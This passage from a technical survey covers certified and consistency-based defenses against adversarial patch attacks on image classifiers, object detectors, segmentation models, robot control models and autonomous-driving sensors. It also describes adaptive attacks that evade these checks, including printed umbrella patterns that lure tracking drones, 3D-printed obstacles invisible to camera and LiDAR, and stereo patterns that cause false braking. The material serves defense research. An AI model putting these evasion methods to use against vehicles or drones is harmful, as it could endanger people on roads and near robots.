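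The patch version allows a similar check on SpaNN. SpaNN was 96.6% accurate in the two-patch test, where half the images were clean, so its false alarm and miss rates add up to 6.8%. If the underlying classifier is right on 80% of clean images, adding up the errors as Tramèr does implies that the detector would be robust to two patches on at least 73% of images. If that held against every attack, it would imply a slow classifier that corrects one patch on 73% of images, compared with PatchCleanser's certified 62.1% for patches covering 2% of the image. Both numbers could be right, because the patch sizes may differ and a certificate gives only a lower bound. Still, the comparison is a reason to expect that a better two-patch attack would lower SpaNN's accuracy.

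The theorem requires a detector that raises no alarm on the clean image, so the extra certificates that HiCert gains by raising more alarms imply nothing about recovery.

Tramèr concedes that the check is weaker for certified defenses, because unlimited computation could produce certificates by brute force. Even so, the factor of two appears in the best results Tramèr found for small changes to the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a classifier certified 39% of images against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a detector certified 37% against changes of up to 8/255.

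### A correct label without an alarm

PatchCleanser never raises an alarm, so nobody finds out when its correction fails. Adding an ordinary masking detector doesn't solve this, because the detector raises an alarm on every successful correction. If PatchCleanser corrects a label that a patch changed, masked copies of the image must have received a different label from the input, and that difference triggers the detector. Zhou and colleagues wanted a system that can raise no alarm when the corrected label is guaranteed. Their example is a passport gate that recognizes a traveler with a partly covered face without calling for help.

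CrossCert runs two recovery defenses, a variant of PatchCleanser and a vote among predictions from small pieces of the image. It returns PatchCleanser's label and raises an alarm if the vote gives a different label or if PatchCleanser falls back on the majority label. In the original algorithm, this fallback can happen even when the label is guaranteed, so the variant applies the second round of masks to every masked copy, not just those with a minority label.

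If both defenses certify a clean image with the same label, both return that label for every patched version and there is no alarm. If only the vote is certified, PatchCleanser may return a wrong label, but the mismatch with the vote will trigger the alarm. Even when neither is certified, CrossCert can sometimes certify detection. For each patch position, it lists the wrong labels an attacker might get from each defense. If no label is on both lists, the attacker cannot make both defenses return the same wrong label.

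On ImageNet with 2% patches, CrossCert guarantees a correct label without an alarm on 39.5% of images. It guarantees that any wrong label will raise an alarm on 63.2%, which includes the first 39.5%. PatchCleanser on its own guarantees a correct label without an alarm on 57.8%. CrossCert therefore protects another 5.3% of images from unnoticed errors, but loses PatchCleanser's guarantee of no alarm on 18.3%.

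The vote is the weaker of the two defenses. When Zhou and colleagues later tested it on its own for *MRCert*, it certified 41.2% of images and labeled only 71.4% of clean images correctly. PatchCleanser labels almost 82% of clean images correctly, so the two presumably disagree on at least one clean image in ten, and each disagreement is a false alarm. The *CrossCert* experiments did not measure the false alarm rate. Replacing the vote with a more accurate defense would improve both guarantees, as long as the new defense didn't fail on the same images as PatchCleanser.

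### Inputs that may already contain a patch

The certificates discussed so far apply to clean test images. A patched image can pass a detector's check with the wrong label, as in the speed limit example. *Patch Robustness Certification for Transformer via Black-box Testing Approach* (Huang, 2023) reports a real case. The model correctly labeled a clean photograph of a mud turtle, but it labeled 53 of the photograph's 122 masked copies "terrapin". After an attack, it labeled all the masked copies "terrapin", and the patched photograph passed as certified.

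A recovery certificate is more informative when it is computed on the input itself. Suppose the system is certified to return the same label for every image that differs from the input by one patch. If the input contains one patch, the clean image is one of those images, so the system returns the label it would have returned without the attack, though that label may still be wrong.

PatchCleanser's condition can certify some inputs. As Zhou and colleagues apply it, an input gets a certificate if every copy with one or two masks has the same label as the unmasked input. But they prove that the condition fails in the case where a certificate matters most. If a clean image meets the condition and the model mislabels a patched version of it, the patched version cannot get a certificate. As in the proof for detection, the copy that hides the patch has the clean image's label, which differs from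 the label of the unmasked patched version.

The patched version of an uncertified image might still receive a certificate, as the turtle did under the simpler check, but that certificate would be for the model's wrong label. Under this rule, no input that fools the model can receive a certificate for the correct label, whatever the attack or the network.

The result depends on comparing the masked copies with the unmasked input. PatchCleanser's own proof requires only that the masked copies agree with one another. Without the comparison, the condition could certify a patched input if every mask, even one that didn't cover the patch, stopped the patch from working, though few attacks are likely to be that fragile.

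MRCert changes both the correction and the certificate:

1. If no one or two masks change the model's label, MRCert returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a mask after which no two further masks change the label. Such a mask has probably hidden the only harmful patch, and MRCert returns the label of that copy.
3. If there is no such mask, it looks for a pair of masks with the same property, in case the input has two patches.
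4. If that fails as well, it returns the model's original label.

The proof has to cover two-patch inputs, even though an attacker with one patch cannot produce them. The defender doesn't know which of the images one patch away from the input is the clean scene, so MRCert must return the same label for all of them, and most have two patches. To certify a label found in step 2, MRCert therefore checks that the label stays the same under three further masks. One hides the additional patch, and the other two are those tested in step 3.

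If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, MRCert corrects and certifies every version of it with one patch. PatchCURE, a faster defense related to PatchCleanser, requires the same condition to correct two patches. The table shows how much each additional mask reduces performance on ImageNet with the same underlying model.

| Masks the label must survive | What is guaranteed for a clean image | 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches |
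|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | PatchCURE corrects every patched version | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| 3 (for some images, a related condition) | MRCert corrects every patched version | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | MRCert corrects and certifies every patched version | 38.7% | 15.6% |

The four-mask condition soon becomes too strict. PatchCURE could not certify a single image against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches, and 427 of the attacked images fooled the model. MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 150 of these, or 35.1%. PatchCURE scored 0%, as it had to under the rule above, so that figure does not measure how well it corrects labels. PatchCURE returned the correct label on 67.6% of all the attacked images, compared with 62.4% for MRCert. With 32-pixel patches the difference was larger, at 62.2% and 49.0%, and MRCert certified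 24.8%. PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for a defender who only wants as many correct labels as possible, while MRCert suits one who needs to know which labels to rely on.

### When an alarm is enough

Detection has higher certified accuracy than correction partly because it uses a weaker definition of success. Tramèr, like Palumbo and colleagues, counts an alarm on an attacked input as a success. In one test on CIFAR-10, Palumbo and colleagues allowed small changes to the whole image, and an adversarially trained network was robust on 44.8% of images. When the network could reject inputs, that figure rose to 63.4%, but it rejected 38.4% of inputs, so perhaps only 25% received a correct label.

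Counting an alarm as a success makes sense if something useful happens after it. A website that checks uploaded photographs can ask for another one, and an attacker who uploads a patched picture delays nobody else. At a passport gate, an officer can take over. A car at speed has only seconds to respond, and its fallback must not depend on the same model reading the same camera image.

The fallback must also cope with people who set off alarms on purpose. Certified detection helps them, because a certificate guarantees an alarm whenever a patch fools the model. An attacker could use a published sticker without knowing anything about the detector. The patch doesn't even have to fool the model, because with 36 masks, changing the label of one masked copy is enough to set off the alarm. One printed sticker beside a road would trigger the fallback in every car that passed.

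Someone who wants to stop a camera from working can also cover the lens or paint over the sign, and no classifier can prevent that. Triggering alarms on purpose adds to the danger mainly where a small sticker is easier to place or harder to notice than those methods. The sticker may not need to touch the sign, since patches in the corner of an image can change the label. Where such attacks are realistic and each fallback is disruptive, recovery is worth using despite its lower certified accuracy, although attackers can still slow PatchCleanser down.

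An operator could also combine detection and correction by accepting the labels that MRCert certifies and sending other suspicious inputs to the fallback. In the test with 16-pixel patches, a detector that caught all 427 successful attacks would have sent every one to the fallback. Accepting the 150 certified labels would have reduced that number to 277.

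## Certificates for object detectors, segmentation and robot control

The masking proofs depend on checking whether two labels match, but many vision systems return something more complicated than a single label. An object detector returns a list of boxes, and hiding half of the picture removes some of them even without an attack, so raising an alarm at every change would flag almost every image. A segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, has to label the pixels under the mask too. A model that lists everything in a photograph can get one item wrong and the rest right. A robot's movements are lists of decimal numbers, which will almost never be identical for two masked copies of an image. Each task therefore needs its own definition of agreement, and some of these definitions are weak.

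### Boxes that must not disappear

In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) proposed the first certified defense for object detectors. It covers only hiding attacks, in which a patch makes an object's box disappear. The defense leaves the object detector unchanged and adds a second program that estimates where there are objects of any kind. The program builds a map of likely objects by classifying a sliding window of features from BagNet-33, the network with small receptive fields used in PatchGuard++. DetectorGuard then erases every part of the map that a predicted box covers, and raises an alarm if a large enough cluster remains.

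BagNet-33 often misses objects, so DetectorGuard raises no alarm when the object detector draws a box where the map is empty. This keeps false alarms low, but an attacker can still make the detector draw boxes for objects that aren't there.

The proof works because the program sets negative scores to zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object from the map can at most reduce every score within the patch's reach to zero. If the remaining scores still form a cluster wherever the patch is placed, removing the object's box leaves that cluster unexplained and triggers the alarm. The attacker can avoid the alarm only if some box covers part of the object. DetectorGuard ignores box labels when it erases the map, so that box may have the wrong label.

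*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of recovery instead of an alarm. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and hides each side of each line in turn to make 120 masked copies. Unless the patch is very large, some of the lines miss it, and hiding the side that contains the patch leaves a clean view of the other side. The object detector runs on the full image and on all the copies. ObjectSeeker drops a box from a masked copy as a duplicate if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the full image. It then groups the remaining boxes and merges each group into one box.

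An attacker could exploit the removal of duplicates by creating a box in the full image that covers just enough of a genuine box to eliminate it. Let g be the true box around the object and b a box that the object detector finds in a copy without the patch. Even if the attacker eliminates b, the box that replaces it covers more than this share of the object:

(0.6 |b| − |b outside g|) / |g|

The vertical bars stand for area. If b lies entirely inside the object and covers half of it, the final box covers more than 30% of the object. In the main tests, an object gets a certificate if this share is above zero for every patch position, so covering a sliver of the object is enough. The certificate also sets no upper limit on the size of the box, so a "pedestrian" box that spans the whole street would satisfy it, although a car could not use that box to steer around the pedestrian.

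The table shows the share of objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs that each defense certified against a patch covering 1% of the image. Both defenses used the same object detector.

| Patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% |
| Near the object | 25.1% | 46.7% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 18.0% |

ObjectSeeker does better even though its certificate also guarantees the class. It never raises an alarm, whereas DetectorGuard raised one on 5.2% of clean images. But ObjectSeeker runs the object detector 120 extra times, while DetectorGuard only about doubles the running time. Both defenses fail to certify most objects when the patch is on the object, as it would be if a person wore it printed on a shirt.

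ObjectSeeker only partly fits Zheng and colleagues' description of certified defenses as limited by a predefined patch size and number. It assumes a single patch, but it can run without a specified patch size, which it needs only to calculate certificates. When the patch didn't touch the object, the share of certified objects hardly changed as the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image.

### A label for every pixel

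Covering part of an image with a black square removes the information a segmentation model uses to label the pixels there. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces Demasked Smoothing, which fills in each masked region before segmenting the image. To detect patches, the method moves a vertical band across the image, uses an inpainting model to predict what the band hides, and segments each completed image. It flags a pixel if any of these segmentations labels it differently from the segmentation of the original image.

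The inpainting model receives only the pixels outside the band, so when the band hides the patch, the completed image is the same with or without the attack. Inpainting therefore doesn't weaken the proof. Trained patch removal has no such guarantee, because the attacker's pixels influence which region it repaints. With Demasked Smoothing, if a pixel raises no alarm on the clean image, no patch within the size bound can change its label without raising an alarm.

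On ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, the method certified the correct label for 63.6% of pixels against a patch covering 1% of the image. It raised false alarms on 20.0% of the correctly labeled pixels. Large surfaces such as sky and road account for much of the certified area. When Yatsura and colleagues gave each of the 150 classes equal weight, the model found 64.5% of a class's pixels on average, but the certificates covered only 32.6%. A patch can hide a small object completely, and an inpainting model will then usually fill the gap with background.

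Recovery requires much larger masks. The researchers make five copies of the image, each showing a different fifth of it in vertical strips, and fill in the rest. A patch no wider than a strip can affect at most two of the copies. If all five give a pixel the same label on the clean image, at least three still do after an attack, and they win the vote. This certified 46.2% of pixels against patches covering 0.5% of the image. Detection leaves the segmentation unchanged, but recovery lowered mean intersection over union on clean images from 53.1% to 24.9%, because it is hard to reconstruct a scene from a fifth of its pixels.

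### Several labels for one image

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each. If it instead required every masked copy to produce the same list of labels, a photograph of a dog, a bicycle and some people would lose its certificate as soon as one mask hid the bicycle. The model predicts all 80 MS-COCO labels in one run, so the same masked copies can be used for every label. The certificate for an image is a lower limit on the number of objects that the model will still list under attack.

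They tighten this limit by using the fact that a single patch can't be in two places. Let v_k(r) be 1 if a patch at position r might remove label k, and 0 if the proof rules that out. The attacker can remove at most

max over r of Σ v_k(r)

labels, where the sum runs over the labels that are really present. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could remove the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top could remove the people. None of the three labels has a certificate of its own, but at least one of them must survive any attack.

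With patches covering 2% of the image, PatchDEMUX had a certified average precision of 44.9%, up from 41.8% without this refinement. On clean images, its average precision was 85.3%, compared with 91.1% for the undefended model.

### Agreement between movements

Robots need a guarantee at least as much as classifiers do. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026), for example, used natural-looking patches to steer robots toward movements the attacker chose. The first certified defense for vision-language-action models appeared in August 2026, when *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapted double masking to continuous movements.

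Each time the robot's controller queries the model, the model returns a short sequence of future movements. The controller carries out the first h steps and then queries the model again with new camera images. Each step consists of D numbers, such as the position of the hand and the opening of the gripper. CertVLA measures the distance of a sequence A from a reference sequence B as

d(A, B) = (1/hD) Σ |Aᵣᵤ − Bᵣᵤ| / ηᵤ(Bᵣᵤ)

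The sum runs over the steps r and the coordinates u. The divisor η is the largest possible change from the reference value within the robot's range. For example, if a coordinate can lie between −1 and 1, the reference value is 0.5 and the other value is 0.2, then the difference of 0.3 is divided by 1.5 and contributes 0.2 to the average. Identical sequences have a distance of 0, and no distance exceeds 1.

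How much distance is acceptable depends on what the masks hide. Covering an empty corner of the table should barely change the movement, while covering the gripper may change it a lot. CertVLA therefore sets a scale for every ordered pair of masks. Let Aᵢ be the movement predicted with mask i, and Aᵢⱼ the movement predicted with mask j added. On a set of clean episodes (attempts at a task), the researchers record d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) at every query and take the value that 95% of the measurements stay below as the scale Qᵢⱼ. The normalized disagreement is then

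zᵢⱼ = d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / (Qᵢⱼ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

At each query, CertVLA looks for a first mask i that agrees with every second mask j, meaning that zᵢⱼ is no larger than a tolerance τ. If it finds one, it carries out Aᵢ and marks the query as certified.

This rule works without knowing where the patch is, for the same reason as PatchCleanser's second round. One of the second masks, j*, hides the whole patch, so the prediction with masks i and j* is the same as on the clean image. Since Aᵢ agreed with the prediction under every second mask, it must be within τ(Qᵢⱼ* + ε) of that clean prediction. Whatever the patch contains, the attacker cannot push a certified movement beyond that distance.

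If no first mask passes, the robot still carries out the movement that came closest to passing among the completed checks, and the query counts as uncertified.

### Setting the tolerance and certifying a whole task

Lu and colleagues set τ using a second group of clean episodes. They give each episode the score

S = max over queries of (min over i of (max over j of zᵢⱼ))

For each query and each first mask, the calculation finds the largest disagreement over all second masks. It keeps the smallest of these values for each query, and the episode's score is the largest value kept. The score is therefore the smallest tolerance at which every query in the episode would pass.

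The researchers sort the scores of n such episodes and set τ to the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

This procedure, called conformal calibration, ensures that a new clean episode from the same source as the calibration episodes passes with a probability of at least 1 − α. Lu and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their main experiments, so the guarantee allows up to half of clean episodes to go without a certificate. Lowering α to 0.05 would raise the guaranteed pass rate to 95%, but it would also raise τ and give the attacker more freedom at every query. The choice of α does not affect the proof that one of the second masks hides the patch.

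An episode receives a certificate only if every query in it passes. The covering argument applies to each query separately, so the patch may move within the image between queries, as it will when the arm or the camera moves. However, the proof treats the attacked region as one square. Robots in these experiments have an outside camera and a wrist camera, and a sticker visible to both will usually appear at different places in the two images. The guarantee then requires each second mask to cover the right place in both images.

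The check can also be slow. With the 8 × 8 set of masks that Lu and colleagues used in some tests, a query takes 66 model runs if the first mask passes and up to 4,161 if none does.

### From consistent movements to a completed task

A movement can be close to a clean prediction and still be wrong. Suppose the first mask hides the bottle that the robot should pick up. The model may then keep the arm still, and adding a second mask may not change that. In that case, the rule would certify keeping the arm still, with or without a patch.

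Lu and colleagues get from consistency to success by adding an assumption they call dual-mask rollout correctness. It holds for a task if the robot succeeds in every episode in which each movement is within the tolerance of some clean prediction with two masks. Under this assumption, a certified episode must end in success. A few hundred model runs are enough to check PatchCleanser's similarly named two-mask correctness on a labeled image. But the robot assumption covers every sequence of movements the tolerance allows, so no finite number of trials can establish it, and the bottle example shows how easily it could fail.

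Even without the bottle problem, an attacker could push the arm slightly in the same direction at every query, because CertVLA compares each movement with a clean prediction from the position the arm has already reached, not from where it would have been without the patch. The model receives new images each time and will often correct the error, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. Averaging also makes some dangerous errors look small. On an arm with seven coordinates, fully reversing the gripper command at every step makes the arm drop what it is holding, but gives a distance of only 1/7 if the other six coordinates don't change.

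A certified movement may also differ from the one the robot would have made without the patch. A patch can make one first mask fail and another pass, and the two masks may lead to different movements. The *MRCert* certificate by Zhou and colleagues rules this out for image labels, but CertVLA has no comparable check. Its guarantee is therefore closer to the weaker guarantee of a silent masking detector.

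### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Lu and colleagues tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. They attacked the models with patches and with printed textures on the objects. Defended success is the share of attacked episodes in which the robot completed its task with CertVLA running. Certified success counts only the successful episodes in which every query also passed.

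| Model | Patch: defended | Patch: certified | Texture: defended | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These are high success rates for robots under attack, but certified success measures only what happened under the attacks tested. A different patch could make more queries fail the check and lower the rate, so certified success, unlike a classifier's certified accuracy, is not a lower limit for every possible patch. Both columns also leave out episodes that received a certificate and still failed. A single such episode would disprove the rollout assumption for its task.

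The 94% for OpenVLA-OFT is also hard to reconcile with the calibration. With α at 0.5, τ is roughly the median calibration score, so about half of new clean episodes should exceed it unless many scores are tied. An attack should not make passing easier, yet at least 94% of the attacked episodes passed. The calibration set may have been very small, many scores may have been tied, or the calibration episodes may have been harder than the test episodes. In the last case, the calibration guarantee wouldn't apply to the test, although the proof of consistency still would.

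The real-robot test used π0.5 on one arm that had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, with ten trials per condition. The robot succeeded in nine trials without a patch and four with a patch. With CertVLA defending against the patch, it succeeded in six, three of which were certified. If the defense had no effect, an improvement at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in three.

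## Consistency checks across time, viewpoints and sensors

A sticker that fools a camera in one frame may fail in the next, when the car has moved closer or the light has changed. A real pedestrian looks like a pedestrian in every frame and from every side, and moves like one. Cars and robots record video, often with several sensors, so a detector can look for contradictions between observations instead of searching each image for a patch. This check doesn't require a bound on the patch's size, but it assumes that the attacker can't make all the observations wrong in the same way.

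### Agreement between neighboring frames

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, compared each video frame with a prediction of it. Their detector estimates the optical flow from an earlier frame to the current one, meaning how far each part of the picture has moved. It adds some random noise to the flow and shifts the earlier frame's pixels accordingly. The result is a pseudo frame that should resemble the current one:

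x̂ₜ = warp(R(xₜ₋ᵢ, xₜ) + α, xₜ₋ᵢ)

Here R estimates the flow between frames t − i and t, and α is the noise. The model then processes both the pseudo frame x̂ₜ and the real frame xₜ. For an object detector, AdvIT takes each box in the pseudo frame, finds its highest intersection over union with any box in the real frame, and averages these values. It raises an alarm if the average is low.

AdvIT detected more than 95% of attacked frames and took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds. The detection rate hardly changed in the adaptive test, where the attacker optimized a perturbation to fool the model on both the current frame and the pseudo frames, averaging over 30 draws of the noise at each step.

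Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT on perturbations too faint for a person to notice, not on patches, and found that stronger perturbations were harder to detect. A faint perturbation computed for one frame probably stops working when shifted to another, but a sticker moves with the object it is on, so the pseudo frame also contains it in the right place. If the sticker fools the model in both frames, the outputs agree. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues) raises this objection to AdvIT. The box comparison also ignores class labels, so it would miss a patch that changes "car" to "person" and leaves the box unchanged. An attacker could also interfere with the flow itself, because patches can corrupt flow estimates, as *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2024) notes.

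### Tracks that fit their labels

PercepGuard, proposed by Man and colleagues, checks whether an object's movement fits its label. An object detector and a tracker supply a sequence of boxes for each object, each with a center, a height and a width. A small recurrent network reads the boxes one at a time and predicts the object's class from them alone. If this class differs from the object detector's label after a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, if a patch makes the object detector label a car as a "person", the car still has a wide box and stays in the middle of the lane at driving speed.

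On real driving videos, PercepGuard raised false alarms on 5% of tracks and needed about five frames to decide. The videos had five frames per second, so five frames showed about a second of movement. Man and colleagues convert the five frames to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but that shorter span may reveal much less movement.

PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of the patches that weren't designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker also optimized the patch to change the shape and position of the bounding boxes so that the recurrent network classified the track as a person's. The detection rate then fell to 98.7% for patches 20 pixels wide and 85.7% for patches 60 pixels wide, which cover about 2% of the image. When the attacker could change everything but the sky, PercepGuard detected only 42% of attacks.

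To make evasion harder, Man and colleagues gave the network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. In simulation, this version detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks with 60-pixel patches. They attribute the whole improvement over 85.7% to the speed data, but the two figures come from different datasets, and the false alarm rate was higher in simulation, at about 8%. The speed data did help, since detection dropped to 85.3% when the attacker also falsified the speed sensor, and to 72.7% when the attacker falsified the LiDAR as well.

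In road tests, the team used a monitor or projector to show patches and pictures of people and stop signs on the back of a moving vehicle. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks and missed two at about 2 miles per hour, a plausible walking speed. This was a mild test because the optimized patches were only 20 pixels wide, a size that rarely evaded PercepGuard even in simulation.

Other researchers got weaker results with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.781 on a test with 147 attacked sequences. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that caught 99% of attacks with 5% false alarms would score about 0.97 on equal numbers of clean and attacked tracks.

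A more basic limitation is that PercepGuard compares the track only with the label, so an attacker can leave the label correct and falsify the position instead. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts boxes slightly to mislead a car about where another vehicle is going. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

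### One umbrella against three checks

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks drones that follow a person. The drone judges distance by the size of the tracking box and flies forward when the box shrinks. In the attack, the person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern. The tracker draws its box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone flies closer until the person can catch it with a net gun or knock it down.

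The researchers then optimized the pattern to produce false boxes that would also pass a consistency check. They tested PercepGuard and VOGUES. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with one from a separate object detector and checks whether the person's pose changes naturally over time. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers.

| Check | No umbrella | Ordinary umbrella | Pattern that ignores the check | Pattern designed to pass it |
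|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard has little inconsistency to detect, since the label "person" is correct and a person farther away would also produce a small, upright box. VOGUES raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so more often for an ordinary umbrella. Adjusting it to ignore umbrellas would probably make it miss the attack too.

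Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) argued in *VOGUES* that evading their check takes perturbations 30 times stronger than those used in earlier attacks on trackers. That is an obstacle for an attacker who must keep changes faint, but a printed umbrella can have any colors. Making the pattern pass the checks lowered its success score by about 10 percentage points at most, and on one tracker the score rose.

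The third check, VisionGuard, predicts the drone's motion from its recent states and looks for deviations. It missed the attack at every threshold tested, including those that caused false alarms during ordinary tracking. This result comes from a single simulated attack sequence, and the tests of the other two checks used recorded video, so nobody has shown the evasion in flight. In flight tests without a consistency check, a printed umbrella made one small commercial drone crash in 6 of 10 flights and another in 8 of 10.

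Movement can even help the attacker. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern whose effect changes with the viewing angle. As the observing car moves, its estimate of the camouflaged object's position drifts smoothly, which makes the car brake unnecessarily. A check for sudden jumps between frames would not detect this drift.

### Objects that belong together

A sink in the middle of a road is suspicious even in a single frame. SCEME, an earlier detector that Man and colleagues compared with theirs, checks for this kind of mismatch between an object and its context. For each object, it computes a context profile, a set of numbers that describes how the object relates to the other objects, the background and the whole scene. An autoencoder for the object's predicted class, trained on clean scenes, then reconstructs the profile, and SCEME raises an alarm if the reconstruction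 error is above a threshold.

In the comparison, the attacker altered cars so that the object detector labeled them as people. At a 5% false alarm rate, PercepGuard detected 98% of these attacks, and SCEME detected fewer. SCEME's performance also varied with the number of objects in the scene. The attacker did not try to evade either check, so the comparison does not test them against adaptive attackers. Man and colleagues say context checks may be vulnerable to such attackers.

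An attacker can often evade a check on scene context by choosing a wrong label that fits the scene. A person in the road ahead could be a pedestrian crossing in front of a waiting car, and a 100 km/h sign looks as natural beside a road as a 50 km/h sign. When Man and colleagues fed part of SCEME's profile to their recurrent network over five frames, it detected 98% of the attacks with 3% false alarms. They didn't test this combination against an adaptive attacker.

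A language model can make similar judgments in words. In a case study from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a driving agent sees a stop sign for three frames before the attack changes the sign's label to "speed limit", and the agent detects the change. But a sticker is usually in place before the car arrives. If it causes the wrong label from the first frame in which the sign is legible, the label never changes and this check misses the attack.

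### Moving the camera

A camera that can move need not wait for a revealing view. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, trained one network to interpret what the camera sees and another to choose its next movement. After each view oₜ, the first network updates a summary b of everything seen so far and predicts a label y. The second ideally picks the movement that most reduces the uncertainty about that label:

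H(y | bₜ₋₁) − H(y | bₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here H is the entropy of the possible labels instead of pixel values. The system returns a label after at most four steps and has no rule for raising an alarm. A defender could add one by comparing the first label with the last, but would need to test it separately. Wu and colleagues prove that their training objective favors informative views, given unlimited data and model capacity, but not that the final label is correct under attack.

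The tests used simulated 3D faces with patches covering 8% of the image. In a dodging attack, the patch keeps the system from recognizing the wearer, and in an impersonation attack, it makes the system identify the wearer as someone else. The adaptive attacker, who optimized the patch over many possible camera movements, succeeded in 22.1% of dodging attempts and 8.3% of impersonation attempts, compared with 100% for both without a defense.

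A simpler defense, which moves the camera at random and combines the views, held three kinds of impersonation patch to success rates between 4% and 8%. But patches optimized to work across a range of viewing angles still succeeded 77% of the time. Adding random views therefore protects well only against patches that depend on a particular view, and expectation over transformation is designed to remove that dependence. The trained system cut the success rate of the same patches to 7.2%, so choosing and combining views well matters more than having several.

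*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 16 steps and trained it by trial and error to plan further ahead. The evaluation also used stronger attacks, including one that used exact gradients through the whole sequence of movements and others that targeted each of the two networks separately. The highest attack success rates were 14.4% for dodging and 7.4% for impersonation. On scanned 3D objects, with patches covering 20% of the object's bounding box, ordinary attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded 29% of the time.

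These figures come from simulation, where the camera can move freely around its subject. A camera at an entrance might achieve something similar, but one fixed to a car can't leave the lane to view a sign from the side.

### Cameras and LiDAR

LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and records a scene's shape as a cloud of points. A flat sticker changes a surface's color but barely changes its shape. If a patch hides a parked car from the camera, LiDAR should still detect an obstacle, and the disagreement could trigger an alarm. Many self-driving systems already combine cameras and LiDAR, mainly for accuracy, and researchers have widely regarded this as a general defense. It protects less against misread signs, because a sign's shape reveals little about the digits on it.

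In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged the assumption that at least one sensor stays reliable. They changed the shape of a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, by moving the points that define its surface. This alters both the LiDAR points and the object's shading and outline in the camera image. To optimize both effects at once, the researchers simulated each sensor in a way that let them calculate gradients, including a smooth approximation of the step that sorts LiDAR points into cells. The attacker then 3D-prints the object and leaves it on the road.

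The attack counted as successful only if both sensors missed the object. It worked in more than 90% of digital tests, which used three types of object and 100 recorded driving scenes. The physical evidence comes in two parts:

- **LiDAR on a real vehicle:** the system detected a printed 75-centimeter cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary cube.
- **Both sensors on a miniature road:** the system missed a printed cone at 18 of 20 positions and detected an ordinary one at 19.

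In a driving simulator, Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none. Neither sensor detected the altered cone in any frame, so a check for disagreement between the sensors would not have raised an alarm.

The attacker must be able to change the shape of a solid object for this, and a sticker on an existing car wouldn't have the same effect. Cao and colleagues tested only systems that combine the sensors' results by fixed rules, not with a neural network. They suggest adding radar or more viewpoints, but point out that an object's shape may affect radar too.

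### Two cameras that agree on the wrong distance

A stereo camera relies on agreement between views to measure distance. It has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images. The difference d, called the disparity, gives the distance Z:

Z = f B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. For each point x in the left image, the system looks for the disparity with the lowest matching cost C(x, d), meaning that the two images look most alike there. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeating patterns cause trouble. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then for any whole number n

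C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

and several disparities match almost equally well. Suppose f is 800 pixels and B is 10 centimeters. An obstacle 10 meters away has a disparity of 8 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a disparity of 4 also fits and puts it at 20 meters, while a disparity of 12 puts it at 6.7 meters.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns, without any machine learning, to control the distance a system measures. With the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer. Neural networks that estimate depth had a similar weakness. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes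 a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle and says a small, well-placed pattern can be enough.

*DepthVanish* had found the opposite for simple repetition inside a patch, where an object 7 meters away was estimated to be 7.1 meters away. The new attack exploits how stereo cameras sample pixels and align their two images, which may explain the difference.

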